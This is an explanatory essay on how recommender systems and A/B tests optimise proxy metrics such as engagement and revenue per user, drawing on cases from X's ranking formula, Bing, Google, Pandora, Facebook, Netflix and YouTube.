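# Revenue per User and Other Proxy Metrics as Targets for Recommender Systems

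## What a recommender system is told to maximise

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large set to show a particular person. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples; online shops and music services also use recommenders. According to Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Amazon put the first widely known recommender into large-scale use in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Social networks came to rely on them only in the 2010s.

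Software can rank items only by a number. The people who run it mostly want things that are hard to measure or can't be measured until years later, such as a company that still makes money in ten years, users who are better off, and a well-informed public. So they use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Many proxies are forms of engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares, time spent and return visits. Others are amounts of money, such as average revenue per user (ARPU), which is a period's revenue divided by the number of users the firm counts in that period. If 1,000 users bring in $2,000, ARPU is $2. If 200 users who brought in only $100 between them leave, ARPU rises to about $2.38, although the firm has lost both users and revenue.

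The standard worry about proxies goes back to central banking. In the early 1970s, several central banks adopted as targets monetary measures that had moved steadily with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the lesson in 1975, as Thomas and Uminsky recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020). Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The law does not specify how fast or how far a given measure will drift, but researchers have since built formal models of that.

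### From candidates to an ordered feed

A large platform holds too many items to examine each one for each visitor, so it works in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and industry veterans, describes four. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation makes a quick, rough selection from what remains. Ranking gives each candidate a score for this user at this moment, and re-ranking adjusts the order for side goals such as variety. According to a Google course page, candidate generation on YouTube cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, and a second model picks the ten or so to display.

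Ranking is where the proxy does most of its work, and the social network X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually open view of it. In January 2026 X published the code and a description of its "For You" feed. A neural network takes in the user's past likes, replies and other actions, together with a candidate post, and outputs the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions on this post. Some are welcome (like, reply, repost, follow the author) and some are not (mute, block, report). A simple formula then combines them:

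Final score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

The system sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top ones.

According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, nearly all the big platforms' systems base their predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Behavioural data is more useful for this than age or location because there is so much more of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves over half a million records. The predictions are still poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts.

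X published its weights in August 2026. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like from a given user, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. From these three actions it scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or 0.0766. A provocative opinion has only a 4% chance of a like but a 3% chance of a reply, and the same chance of a report, so it scores 0.1466 and ranks above the photo. If its chance of a report were 0.04%, its score would drop to 0.0764, just below the photo's.

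JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer and that the formula does not count likes or reports a post has already received. People who divided 234 by 0.5 after the August release were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are much rarer than likes, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and need a large weight to affect the score materially. By the same reading, the system adjusts the score after adding up the weighted probabilities. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%.

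### Where the metric acts

A recommender can have more than one objective, because a metric can serve as the target in training the model, in weighting the ranking score, or in deciding whether to launch a change. These objectives can conflict, and different people control them.

During training, the metric serves as the label. Engineers train the prediction model on records of past behaviour, and someone has to decide which records count as positive cases, such as all clicks or only those followed by half a minute of reading. Training adjusts the model to reduce a cost function, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The label is itself a proxy. Thomas and Uminsky recount a medical case in which researchers searched patients' records for the best predictors of a stroke, which turned out to include accidental injuries and colonoscopies. The records contained billing codes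 for strokes, which only diagnosed patients could have, so the model had largely identified people who use a lot of health care.

Only this training signal is strictly a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and that engineers train a learning system to maximise. The term fits some designs better than others. A model like X's does well in training when its probabilities are accurate, including when it correctly predicts that nobody will like a post. The system favours posts that are likely to be liked only afterwards, when it sorts them by score. Other designs combine these two steps in training. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train a network to output the value of showing an item directly. In reinforcement learning, where software learns from the results of its own actions, a click can itself be the reward.

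People choose the weights. JOPR found them in the August code as constants in a configuration file, although X wrote in January that it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature from its system so that the network learns what is relevant from behaviour alone. The network estimates how likely a reply is, but a person decided that the chance of a reply should count ten times as much as the chance of a like. The blog also describes a change that, under certain conditions, raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. A change like that alters what the feed shows without any new training.

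Such changes are frequent. Twitter kept the weights apart from the code when it first published its formula in 2023 because staff adjusted them so often, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The August 2026 weights have since changed too. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user called Mick reads a release from late 2026 as giving a like a weight of 0.708. The list of predictions also changes. The 2023 formula apparently left out dwelling (pausing on a post while scrolling), an omission Narayanan approved of because people pause on trash they would never choose to share. By January 2026 dwelling was on X's list. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, described work on models that better predict viewing time and whether a user reads a post to the end. X had not explained how much these predictions would count beside the existing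 signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

Nobody can tell from the formula alone what effect a weight will have. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned that the posts' reach might have grown by less or more than that. To measure the effect, a company runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results.

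Teams use the metric a third time in A/B tests, to decide what to launch. A team proposes a new model, a new weight or a bigger button, tests it, and releases it if the chosen metric goes up. Teams usually also set guardrail metrics, such as loading time or the number of users who hide posts, which a change must not worsen even if it improves the main target. A guardrail protects only against harm that the test can detect, so a small loss can go unnoticed if the measure is noisy.

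Choosing which changes to launch by their effect on a metric optimises the product for that metric, even though no learning system receives the launch criterion as a reward and each decision may look like ordinary caution. Suppose a company runs 2,000 tests in a year and launches 200 changes, each of which raises the metric by 0.1%. Together they raise it by about 22%. The product also accumulates any other effects those changes share, whether or not the company measures them. This selection also affects parts of the product that the ranking model does not control, such as notifications and layout. It will even favour a fault that raises the metric, as a ranking bug at Microsoft's search engine Bing once did for revenue per user.

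### Why clicks win over benefit

A metric has to meet several practical requirements before a team can use it to decide what to launch. The company must be able to log it for everyone in the test. It must move within days, because most tests last a week or two and other teams are waiting. It must respond to what the team itself can change. It must be sensitive enough to show small effects, since most improvements to a mature product are small. And it must matter to the business, or no manager will accept it.

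Consider a team that runs a news feed and would like readers to be better informed. It could count clicks on stories, or it could ask people whether the feed was worth their time. A standard rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each version of a test is

*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measure from user to user and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. If half of all users click on at least one story a day, σ² is 0.25. To detect a relative change of 1%, from 50% to 50.5%, the team needs about 160,000 users in each version, which a large platform can spare several times over. Now suppose that half of those who answer the survey call the feed worthwhile. The arithmetic is identical, but the 160,000 must be people who answered. If one user in a thousand does so, each version needs 160 million users.

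Benefits that a survey can capture are relatively easy to measure. It is harder to measure whether someone understands a public question better after a year of reading, because that also depends on school, friends, television and events, and hardly responds to anything the team did this month. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of an investigative article that took months to research and may shape how a reader sees a complex issue, but is logged as one click, the same as a celebrity photograph.

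Companies also have a business reason to tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits. These represent attention that they can sell to advertisers, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues. Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. So a team that sincerely wants to inform its readers may still decide what to launch based on clicks, because it can measure them within a week.

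Some engagement can still be evidence of benefit. Moehring and colleagues separate impulsive signals from deliberate ones, and ambiguous signals from clear ones. A long comment, a bookmark or a search for a particular topic takes some effort and probably reveals more about what the user wants than a tap does. But taps are far more common, and a short test needs a lot of data. They also want platforms to run experiments of 12 months or longer with holdout groups, users whom the company excludes from a change so that it can measure the lasting effect. Longer experiments would reduce the need for signals that accumulate quickly, but they could still measure only clicks.

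### Whose intention the metric serves

Critics often complain that a recommender does something its designers did not intend. This complaint is hard to assess without knowing which intention the critics mean.

A firm may tell its recommender system to maximise average revenue per user (ARPU) as a proxy for long-term profit. A team can raise this quarter's ARPU by raising the ad load, the number of advertisements per page, session or hour. If enough users tire of the extra advertisements and leave the following year, raising ARPU will have reduced long-term profit.

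A recommender system's goal may be profit, or it may be the user's benefit, which Moehring and colleagues tie to people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences rather than their momentary impulses. Profit and benefit often coincide, since people come back to things that are good for them, but they can conflict. Narayanan's essay on recommendation algorithms gives the example of online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Very few people click on any advertisement, so if one viewer in a thousand clicks on these out of morbid curiosity, they count as a success, and the click rate does not reflect the disgust of the many who recoil. The advertiser gets its clicks, but the reader and the website that carries the advertisement are both worse off, and neither has much power to change it. Conversely, a feed that told people what they wanted to know in two minutes would suit them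 but do badly on session length.

A feed can please both the firm and the user but still harm the wider public. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* calls such harms externalities for democratic societies, and points to research on recommenders that exposed American users to far-right movements and to conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Exposure is weaker evidence of harm than a change in belief or conduct. But if such harm exists, asking users whether they enjoyed the feed would not detect it.

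A proxy can therefore serve one of these aims while failing another. A company whose metric damages its own long-term profit has good reason to replace it once it notices. If the metric harms only users or the public, the company lacks that incentive, and pressure to change it has to come from elsewhere. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require platforms to publish the weights in their ranking scores and the metrics by which they judge their product teams.

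## Revenue per user as the test of a change

The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the metric experimenters use to pick the winner of an A/B test. Average revenue per user (ARPU) is a convenient OEC because companies already log every payment and their managers care about revenue.

Microsoft used revenue per user to choose a design for the "Find a home" box on MSN Real Estate, a property site. The box sent visitors to partner sites, which paid Microsoft a referral fee. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a test of six designs, including the existing one, with average revenue per user (ARPU) as the sole component of the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). The winning design raised revenue by almost 10% because more visitors clicked on the box.

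Not much could go wrong here, because referral fees were the site's main income and someone who clicks on a box marked "Find a home" is probably looking for a home. The team could not tell from average revenue per user whether the extra visitors found anything useful on the partner sites, but it had no particular reason to think that the new box made the rest of the page worse.

### The Bing bug

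A ranking bug at Bing made the ordinary search results (those that aren't advertisements) very poor during an experiment. Queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Both metrics were close to the top goals of Bing's executives, who wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. If Bing had judged the experiment by these two metrics, it would have kept the bug.

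Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who did not find what they wanted searched again, and each new search brought up another page with advertisements. People also clicked on the advertisements more, because these had not improved but were now more relevant than the results around them. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earning more for a while and then losing customers to its competitors. They give no measurement of how many users Bing would have lost, so the later loss is an inference, but it is a reasonable one because people can easily switch to another search engine.

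To find a better criterion, they broke the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If poor results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If the same users later have only nine sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800, below the original 20,000.

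The number of users per month can't be a criterion in an A/B test, because the design of the test fixes it. If the company assigns half of its users to each version, the two groups will be about equal in size whichever version is better (if they aren't, the test is probably faulty). Queries per session is ambiguous, because it falls both when people finish quickly and when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues want it to fall, but only if users complete their task. Sessions per user should rise if people are satisfied and come back, so Bing made it a key component of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC). The company still had to assume that a better product would attract more users each month, which a controlled test cannot check.

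Bing still looked for changes that raised ARPU, provided they did not make the user metrics worse. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a feature that let advertisers add links to particular pages of their sites below an advertisement. In the test, the links raised revenue but degraded the user metrics, probably because they took up more vertical space. The team then lowered the average number of advertisements per query to make room. After this change, the feature still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users. If ARPU had been the only criterion, the first version would have passed without the correction.

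An even larger gain came in 2012, when Bing lengthened the headlines of advertisements by adding the first line of the text below them. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, reports that revenue rose by 12%, or over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main user metrics. A few hours into the test, the change set off an automatic alert for revenue that was too high. Bing had such alerts because a very large gain usually means a serious bug, such as double billing or a page that shows only advertisements. This gain was real, and Bing replicated it several times over a long period.

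These are all search cases, and user behavior is easier to interpret in search than in a feed. People search with a task in mind, so a second query for the same thing suggests that the first didn't work. In a feed there is often no task to finish, and it is hard to say whether viewing forty posts in a session is better than viewing twenty. Return visits are also harder to interpret, since an app can bring people back with notifications.

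The mechanism behind the revenue gain also applies to recommenders. A recommender that mixes paid and unpaid items can earn more per visit when the unpaid ones get worse, if people keep looking. An online shop with poor suggestions may sell more sponsored placements because customers have to view more pages. Advertising in chat assistants, which a later section covers, could create the same incentive. Bing's practice of treating revenue as the aim and user metrics as a constraint can be used for recommenders too, but a feed needs a different constraint from queries per session.

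### Lifetime value and departing users

Kohavi and colleagues recommend that companies choose their OEC with lifetime value in mind. This is the total revenue or profit that a company expects from a user over the whole time they stay. If a user brings in *m* dollars a month and a share *r* of users stays from each month to the next, lifetime value is

*m* + *mr* + *mr*² + … = *m* / (1 − *r*)

A hypothetical app earns $1.00 per user per month and keeps 98% of its users from one month to the next. A user's lifetime value is $1.00 / 0.02, or $50. The company then increases the ad load. Monthly revenue per user rises to $1.30 and retention falls to 97%, so lifetime value falls to $1.30 / 0.03, or about $43. The change has raised revenue per user by 30% but made each new user worth 13% less.

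The loss takes a long time to show up in the accounts. If the company followed two equal groups of new users, one on each version, the group with more ads would bring in more money every month for just over two years, and its running total would stay ahead for about six years. Most managers would have called the change a success long before then. They might be right, because money now is worth more than money later. A company that discounts future revenue by more than about 17% a year would do better with the heavier ad load.

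In this example the company could find the problem quickly if it measured retention. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes in the previous section, it would need only about 4,000 users in each version to detect a fall in monthly retention from 98% to 97%. The main difficulty is that people may take many months to react to a change, so a short test would show only part of the fall.

ARPU can also rise when low-spending users leave. Suppose 80 users bring in $1 each and 20 bring in $10 each, and a change drives away 40 of the $1 users. Revenue falls from $280 to $240, but ARPU rises from $2.80 to $4.00.

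Random assignment prevents this error if the company divides revenue by everyone it assigned to a version, including those who never came back. With 100 people in each group, the old version earns $2.80 per assigned user and the new one $2.40. If analysts divide by the users still active at the end, the error returns, because the change has affected who is still active. The error also affects any comparison of this quarter's ARPU with last quarter's, because those users were not randomly assigned. Random assignment also doesn't account for people who never sign up because they have heard that the service is full of advertisements, since they are missing from both groups.

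### Long-run experiments on ad load

Google found that showing more advertisements can also reduce revenue when users stay but click less. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied "ads blindness", a lasting fall in users' propensity to click on search advertisements, and its opposite, "ads sightedness". In an invented example, a results page has two advertisements, each with a 5% chance of a click that earns $0.50, so the page earns 5 cents on average. Adding a third advertisement lowers the chance for each to 4%, but the page earns 6 cents. If users then learn to ignore advertisements and the chance drops to 3.2%, the page earns 4.8 cents, less than it did with two.

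This learning is difficult to measure because two groups that see different numbers of advertisements will click differently from the first day. Google therefore kept the same users (strictly, the same browser cookies) in each group for about three months and then showed both groups identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from their earlier experience.

This method gives an answer only at the end, so Google ran another experiment alongside it. Each day, Google drew a new set of ordinary users and gave them the changed version for that day only. The team compared them with people who had seen the changed version for weeks, which let it follow users' learning as it happened. Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

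*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the research paper on the same work, attributes both blindness and sightedness to how relevant the earlier advertisements were and how good the pages behind them were. In a blog post about the paper, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), the entrepreneur Greg Linden explains that a higher ad load lowers average quality because the search engine has to go deeper into its stock of advertisements to fill more places.

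Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed the formula that ranks search ads to account for their long-term effect on users, and it later cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. It also built an OEC that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, which a later section explains. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the mobile cut was good for both users and the business, but their post gives no revenue figure, and they were writing about their own employer. The cut itself is stronger evidence, because a company that depends on advertising is unlikely to give up half of its mobile ad load unless it trusts its own measurements.

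The most detailed public experiment comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service whose free version plays audio advertisements. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses almost 35 million listeners whom Pandora assigned at random and kept in the same group for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups got three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two advertisements per break. A larger control group got the usual schedule of four breaks an hour, with an average of one and a half advertisements per break.

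Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot, and it ran the experiment only in its mobile app, so the number of advertisements heard per hour differed less between groups than planned. The group with the heaviest schedule heard about 5.0 an hour, and the group with the lightest heard about 2.7.

Listening changed slowly, and the effects settled only after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, the group with the heaviest ad load listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the lightest ad load listened for 1.8% more. A 1% increase in ad load reduced listening by about 0.02% in the early months and by 0.07% at the end, so a test of a month or two would have understated the effect by a factor of three.

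At Pandora, each additional advertisement per hour reduced total listening by about 2.1%. Goli and colleagues attribute about 40% of that fall to people who did not listen at all in the final month. An analysis of only active listeners would have missed this part of the fall.

Even after tripling, the effect was small. One additional advertisement per hour, an increase of about 28% over the usual load, raised the share of listeners who had stopped by the end by only a third of a percentage point. In the invented app above, the heavier ad load would have reduced the share of users who stayed by 13 percentage points over the same 21 months, so that example greatly exaggerates what happened at Pandora. By simple multiplication, the group with the heaviest ad load still heard roughly a third more advertisements per person than the control group in the final month, even though it listened less.

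It is unclear whether Pandora would have made more money with a heavier advertising schedule. Additional slots earn money only if advertisers buy them, and in the heaviest group Pandora had room for 8.1 advertisements an hour but played 5.0. Each additional advertisement per hour also raised the share of listeners who paid for a subscription to avoid advertisements by about 0.15 percentage points, which at $4.99 a month is worth about 0.7 cents per listener per month. But more than twice as many people left as subscribed. Goli and colleagues suspect that a uniform increase in advertising would be too costly, but their agreement with Pandora does not allow them to publish a full cost-benefit analysis.

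They also found that a company could not replace a long experiment by comparing listeners who happened to hear more or fewer advertisements. Applied only to the 18 million people in the control group, standard statistical methods overstated the effect on listening hours by a factor of between about 1.7 and 5.5. They also gave the wrong direction for subscriptions, suggesting that more advertisements made people less likely to pay. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advertisement. Someone who listens all day uses up the supply, so long listening causes a low ad load as well as resulting from one.

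Pandora later tested whether different people should hear different numbers of advertisements. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023), in *Personalized Versioning*, the working paper on this experiment, model a listener who chooses between leaving, which is worth nothing, and two versions of the service:

value of the free version = *θ* − *α* × ad load

value of the paid version = *θ* − *β* × price

Here *θ* is what the music is worth to the listener, *α* is how much they dislike advertisements and *β* is how much they dislike paying. A random term for each option covers everything else. More advertisements make the free version worse, which pushes some people to pay and others to leave. If the company can predict which listeners will do each, it can give more advertisements to those who are likely to pay and fewer to those who are likely to leave.

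*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) uses 18 months of data from over seven million users to estimate the effects of personalizing ad load at Pandora. Subscription profit would rise by 7% with no loss of advertising profit. To get the same number of subscribers with a uniform ad load, Pandora would have to raise the load by more than 22%. Consumer welfare would fall by 2% on average, and by more among people who are willing to pay more. These estimates come from reweighted experimental data, so they do not show what happened when Pandora put such a policy into practice. If they are right, the metric works as the company intends but listeners are worse off, and a better long-term measure of revenue would not reveal that.

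### Evidence that users mind advertisements little

So far I have treated advertisements as a cost to the user.

 

Several experiments suggest that this cost is small, or that advertisements bring benefits which offset it.

The largest comes from Facebook, which since 2013 has kept a random 0.5% of its users in a holdout group that sees almost no advertisements. Users enter the group when they open an account and stay in it. In spring 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the holdout group (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2024). They asked each person whether they would stop using Facebook for a month for a set sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States. To make people answer seriously, they told them that the offer might be real, and they carried it out for a small random sample. Of these, 113 people gave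 up Facebook and were paid.

Users who saw no advertisements wanted a median of $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.04 for users who saw them. This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of advertisements on Facebook's median value runs from a reduction of $3.06 a month to an increase of $1.25. Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the advertisements drew these users to other sites, and consider time spent a poor measure of benefit.

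Five of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the study, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from it. That calls for caution, although random assignment over nine years and real payments make the design stronger than most. The survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. If advertisements had already driven away the users who disliked them most, those people would be missing from the group with advertisements, and its median would be too high. Departing users cause the same problem for revenue per user. The study also compares the usual ad load with almost none, so it does not show what would happen if Facebook doubled the usual load.

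Search advertisements may help people. Navdeep Sahni, a marketing professor at Stanford, and his co-author Zhang analysed an experiment in which a search engine showed some users 17% fewer advertisements. According to a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the users who saw more advertisements were more satisfied with the search engine. This is plausible because, unlike an advertisement that interrupts a song, an advertisement for what someone is searching for is a kind of search result. The result also fits Google's finding that good advertisements make people more willing to click.

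The most recent experiment did not depend on a platform's cooperation. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most advertisements for some participants, and for others it replaced the advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each treatment had its own control group.

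Hiding 82% of the advertisements increased active time on Facebook by only 6% over the next six weeks. The effect on overall use was about as small after 19 weeks, and people whose advertisements were hidden did not ask for more money to give up Facebook. Showing badly matched advertisements had a larger effect, reducing active time by 13% in the long run. So people seem to care more about which advertisements they see than about how many. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that the usual ad load, about one advertisement per eight feed items, varied a lot between users, as one would expect if Facebook already personalises it.

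This experiment has limits too. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, the participants had agreed to install it, and up to half of them had dropped out by week 19, though at similar rates in all groups. Nineteen weeks is also much shorter than the 12 to 15 months that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

The results conflict less than they appear to. At Pandora, a 1% increase in ad load reduced listening by 0.07% in the long run. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the same increase reduced time spent by 0.094% in Facebook's holdout experiment and by less than 0.1% in their own. On services like these, a moderate increase in ad load would probably raise ARPU for years, and so raise lifetime value, unless advertisers began to pay less. Google differs because a search engine earns its money from clicks on ads, and people can stop clicking on them without leaving. A company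 therefore has to measure how much of a short-term gain in ARPU lasts, rather than assume that the gain will reverse.

### Recommenders trained on revenue

In all these cases, people used revenue to choose between versions of a product. Engineers can also build revenue into the recommender itself. The simplest way is to rank items by expected sales, the probability that the user buys the item multiplied by its price. A $20 kettle with a 2% chance of a sale scores $0.40, and a $200 coffee machine with a 0.3% chance scores $0.60. The coffee machine ranks first, although the user is far less likely to buy it.

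A shop can use profit instead of price. The review *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a design that assigns a share of the profit from a purchase each to the click, the addition to the basket and the payment. The system maximises the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the probability of that step. This is the same kind of formula as X's ranking score, but the weights are in dollars.

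The shares for the early steps give the system more data to learn from, because clicks are much more common than payments. But they also make engagement a target again. Suppose a shop makes $5 on each sale and assigns $0.10 of it to the click, $0.90 to adding the item to the basket and $4 to the payment. An item with probabilities of 10%, 3% and 1% for the three steps scores 7.7 cents. An item that more people click out of curiosity, with probabilities of 40%, 3% and 0.5%, scores 8.7 cents and ranks higher, although it brings in half as much profit.

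Other researchers have tried to use reinforcement learning to train recommenders on lifetime value. In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015) studied how banks choose which offers to show visitors to their websites. Most systems at the time treated every visit as if it came from a new person and chose the offer most likely to get an immediate click. Theirs considered the whole sequence of a person's visits and tried to maximise total clicks.

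The reward in this system is 1 if the visitor clicks on the offer and 0 if not, rather than an amount of money. The system adds up the rewards over a person's visits and counts each visit 10% less than the one before. The paper uses "lifetime value" to mean clicks per visitor, whereas the ordinary click-through rate is clicks per visit. In one example, a greedy policy gets a click on half of all visits, but nobody comes back, so it scores 0.5 on both measures. A more patient policy gets six clicks from four people over 17 visits, which gives it a lower click-through rate of 0.35 but 1.5 clicks per visitor.

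Theocharous and colleagues consider the second policy more profitable. That may be true in their example of a car maker that leads a customer through several offers before a discount, but the number alone is not enough to show it. Someone who finds the right offer on the first visit and never needs another counts for less than someone who has to come back four times and clicks twice. Bing's queries per session has the same ambiguity.

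They tested the method on records from two banks, with about 200,000 and 4 million interactions, without using the new policy on any customers. They used data from visitors to whom the bank had shown offers at random, and gave more weight to those who had seen what the new policy would have chosen. With seven offers and a policy that picks its top-ranked offer 90% of the time, someone who saw that offer on one visit gets a weight of 6.3, and someone who saw it on two visits in a row gets about 40. As the estimate covers more visits, it comes to depend on a few people with very large weights and becomes less reliable. As expected, the greedy system did better on clicks per visit and the long-term system did better on clicks per visitor. The experiment did not test whether either system made more money for the banks.

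*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), a later paper also from Adobe, keeps this definition of lifetime value as the total number of times a user clicks on or accepts a recommendation over multiple visits. In *Automatic Representation for Lifetime Value Recommender Systems* (2017), Hallak, Mansour and Yom-Tov use the term more broadly for the cumulative gain from a user, and note that companies rarely used reinforcement learning in practice because it was complex to set up and validate. Another option is to use statistical methods that predict the long-term result from short-term measures. A later section covers these methods and a ranking model that Alibaba introduced in 2026.

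In online shops, "lifetime value" can even refer to the value of a product rather than a user. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Lifetime Value in Cold-Start Recommendation* (2021) considers the long-term return from new products that have no sales history. A shop may have good reason to display a new kettle prominently today because it could sell well next year. But a system that maximises this kind of lifetime value can fully meet its target even if the customers who see the kettle leave.

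## From clicks to watch time at YouTube and Netflix

Netflix's early recommender, Cinematch, predicted a stated preference, which is what users say they want or value when asked. The company rented out DVDs by post, and Cinematch estimated how many stars out of five a customer would give a film after watching it. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could cut the error in these estimates by 10%. It published more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about 480,000 customers and asked contestants to predict a few million others.

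The contest measured error as the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(Σ (predicted stars − actual stars)² / number of ratings)

A model that is wrong by 0, 1 and 2 stars on three films has an RMSE of √(5/3), or about 1.29. Because RMSE squares each error, large mistakes count for more than small ones. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, predicting each film's average rating gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, and a team needed 0.8572 to win, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

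Progress was fast at first. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article by a contestant, reports an improvement of more than 8.5% after 18 months. Contestants took until 2009 to achieve the rest of the improvement needed to win.

### Why Netflix did not use the winning system

Netflix did use some of the early results. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes a 2012 blog post in which Netflix explained that a blend of two algorithms had reduced the error to 0.88. That is about three quarters of the improvement the prize required. Before using the algorithms, Netflix's engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take in new ratings as customers added them.

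The winning system was far more complicated, with over 800 models from four teams, according to a reader's comment under FlowingData's *Why $1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012). Netflix tested some of the newer methods and decided that the extra accuracy was not worth the engineering work.

Netflix's business had also changed from mailing DVDs to streaming. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that with DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film. Streaming let Netflix record what people played, on which device, at what time of day, and which recommendations they passed over.

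A lower error doesn't guarantee better recommendations, either. Suppose someone would give one film 4 stars and another 5. A model that predicts 3 and 4 has an RMSE of 1 and puts the films in the right order. A model that predicts 4.55 and 4.45 has an RMSE of 0.55 but puts the worse film first. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. So the order of the first few titles matters much more than accuracy on the thousands the member never sees.

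People also don't always want to watch what they would rate highly. Someone may give five stars to a long documentary about a famine and still choose a comedy on a weekday evening. By June 2012 Netflix was trying to predict what a member would both play and enjoy, according to Engadget's *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations*.

Netflix used retention and medium-term engagement to decide which changes to launch. In 2015 its revenue came mainly from subscriptions, so an extra hour of viewing benefited Netflix mostly if it kept the member subscribed. Cutting monthly cancellations from 3% to 2% makes each member worth 50% more, by the formula for lifetime value in the previous section. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who worked at Netflix, credit years of work on recommendations with reducing the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points.

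Retention is hard to use in a test when few people leave. If 2% of members cancel each month, a team needs about 7.8 million members in each version to detect a relative change of 1% in that rate. Netflix had about 65 million members in total. This is probably one reason it also measured viewing and later designed other rewards, which a later section covers.

### How maximising views favoured misleading thumbnails

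YouTube earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it had a more direct interest in how much people watched. In 2008 it still ranked videos by overall popularity and showed everyone much the same page, according to Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube*. This is the French version of a 2021 account by the YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow. In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system to maximise video views.

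Views went up a lot. But Goodrow, who joined that year, told Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld that some sessions with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewers. In one session, a user searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video with an exciting thumbnail, but the video showed a man talking about the fight. The user gave up within a minute, tried another, and went through four such videos before finding the match.

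That session counted as five views, and a correct first suggestion would have counted as one. A system that learns to maximise views will therefore promote videos that look like the match but aren't. The Bing bug raised revenue in the same way, by making people search again. YouTube's case was worse in one respect, because creators could see what got views and make more of it.

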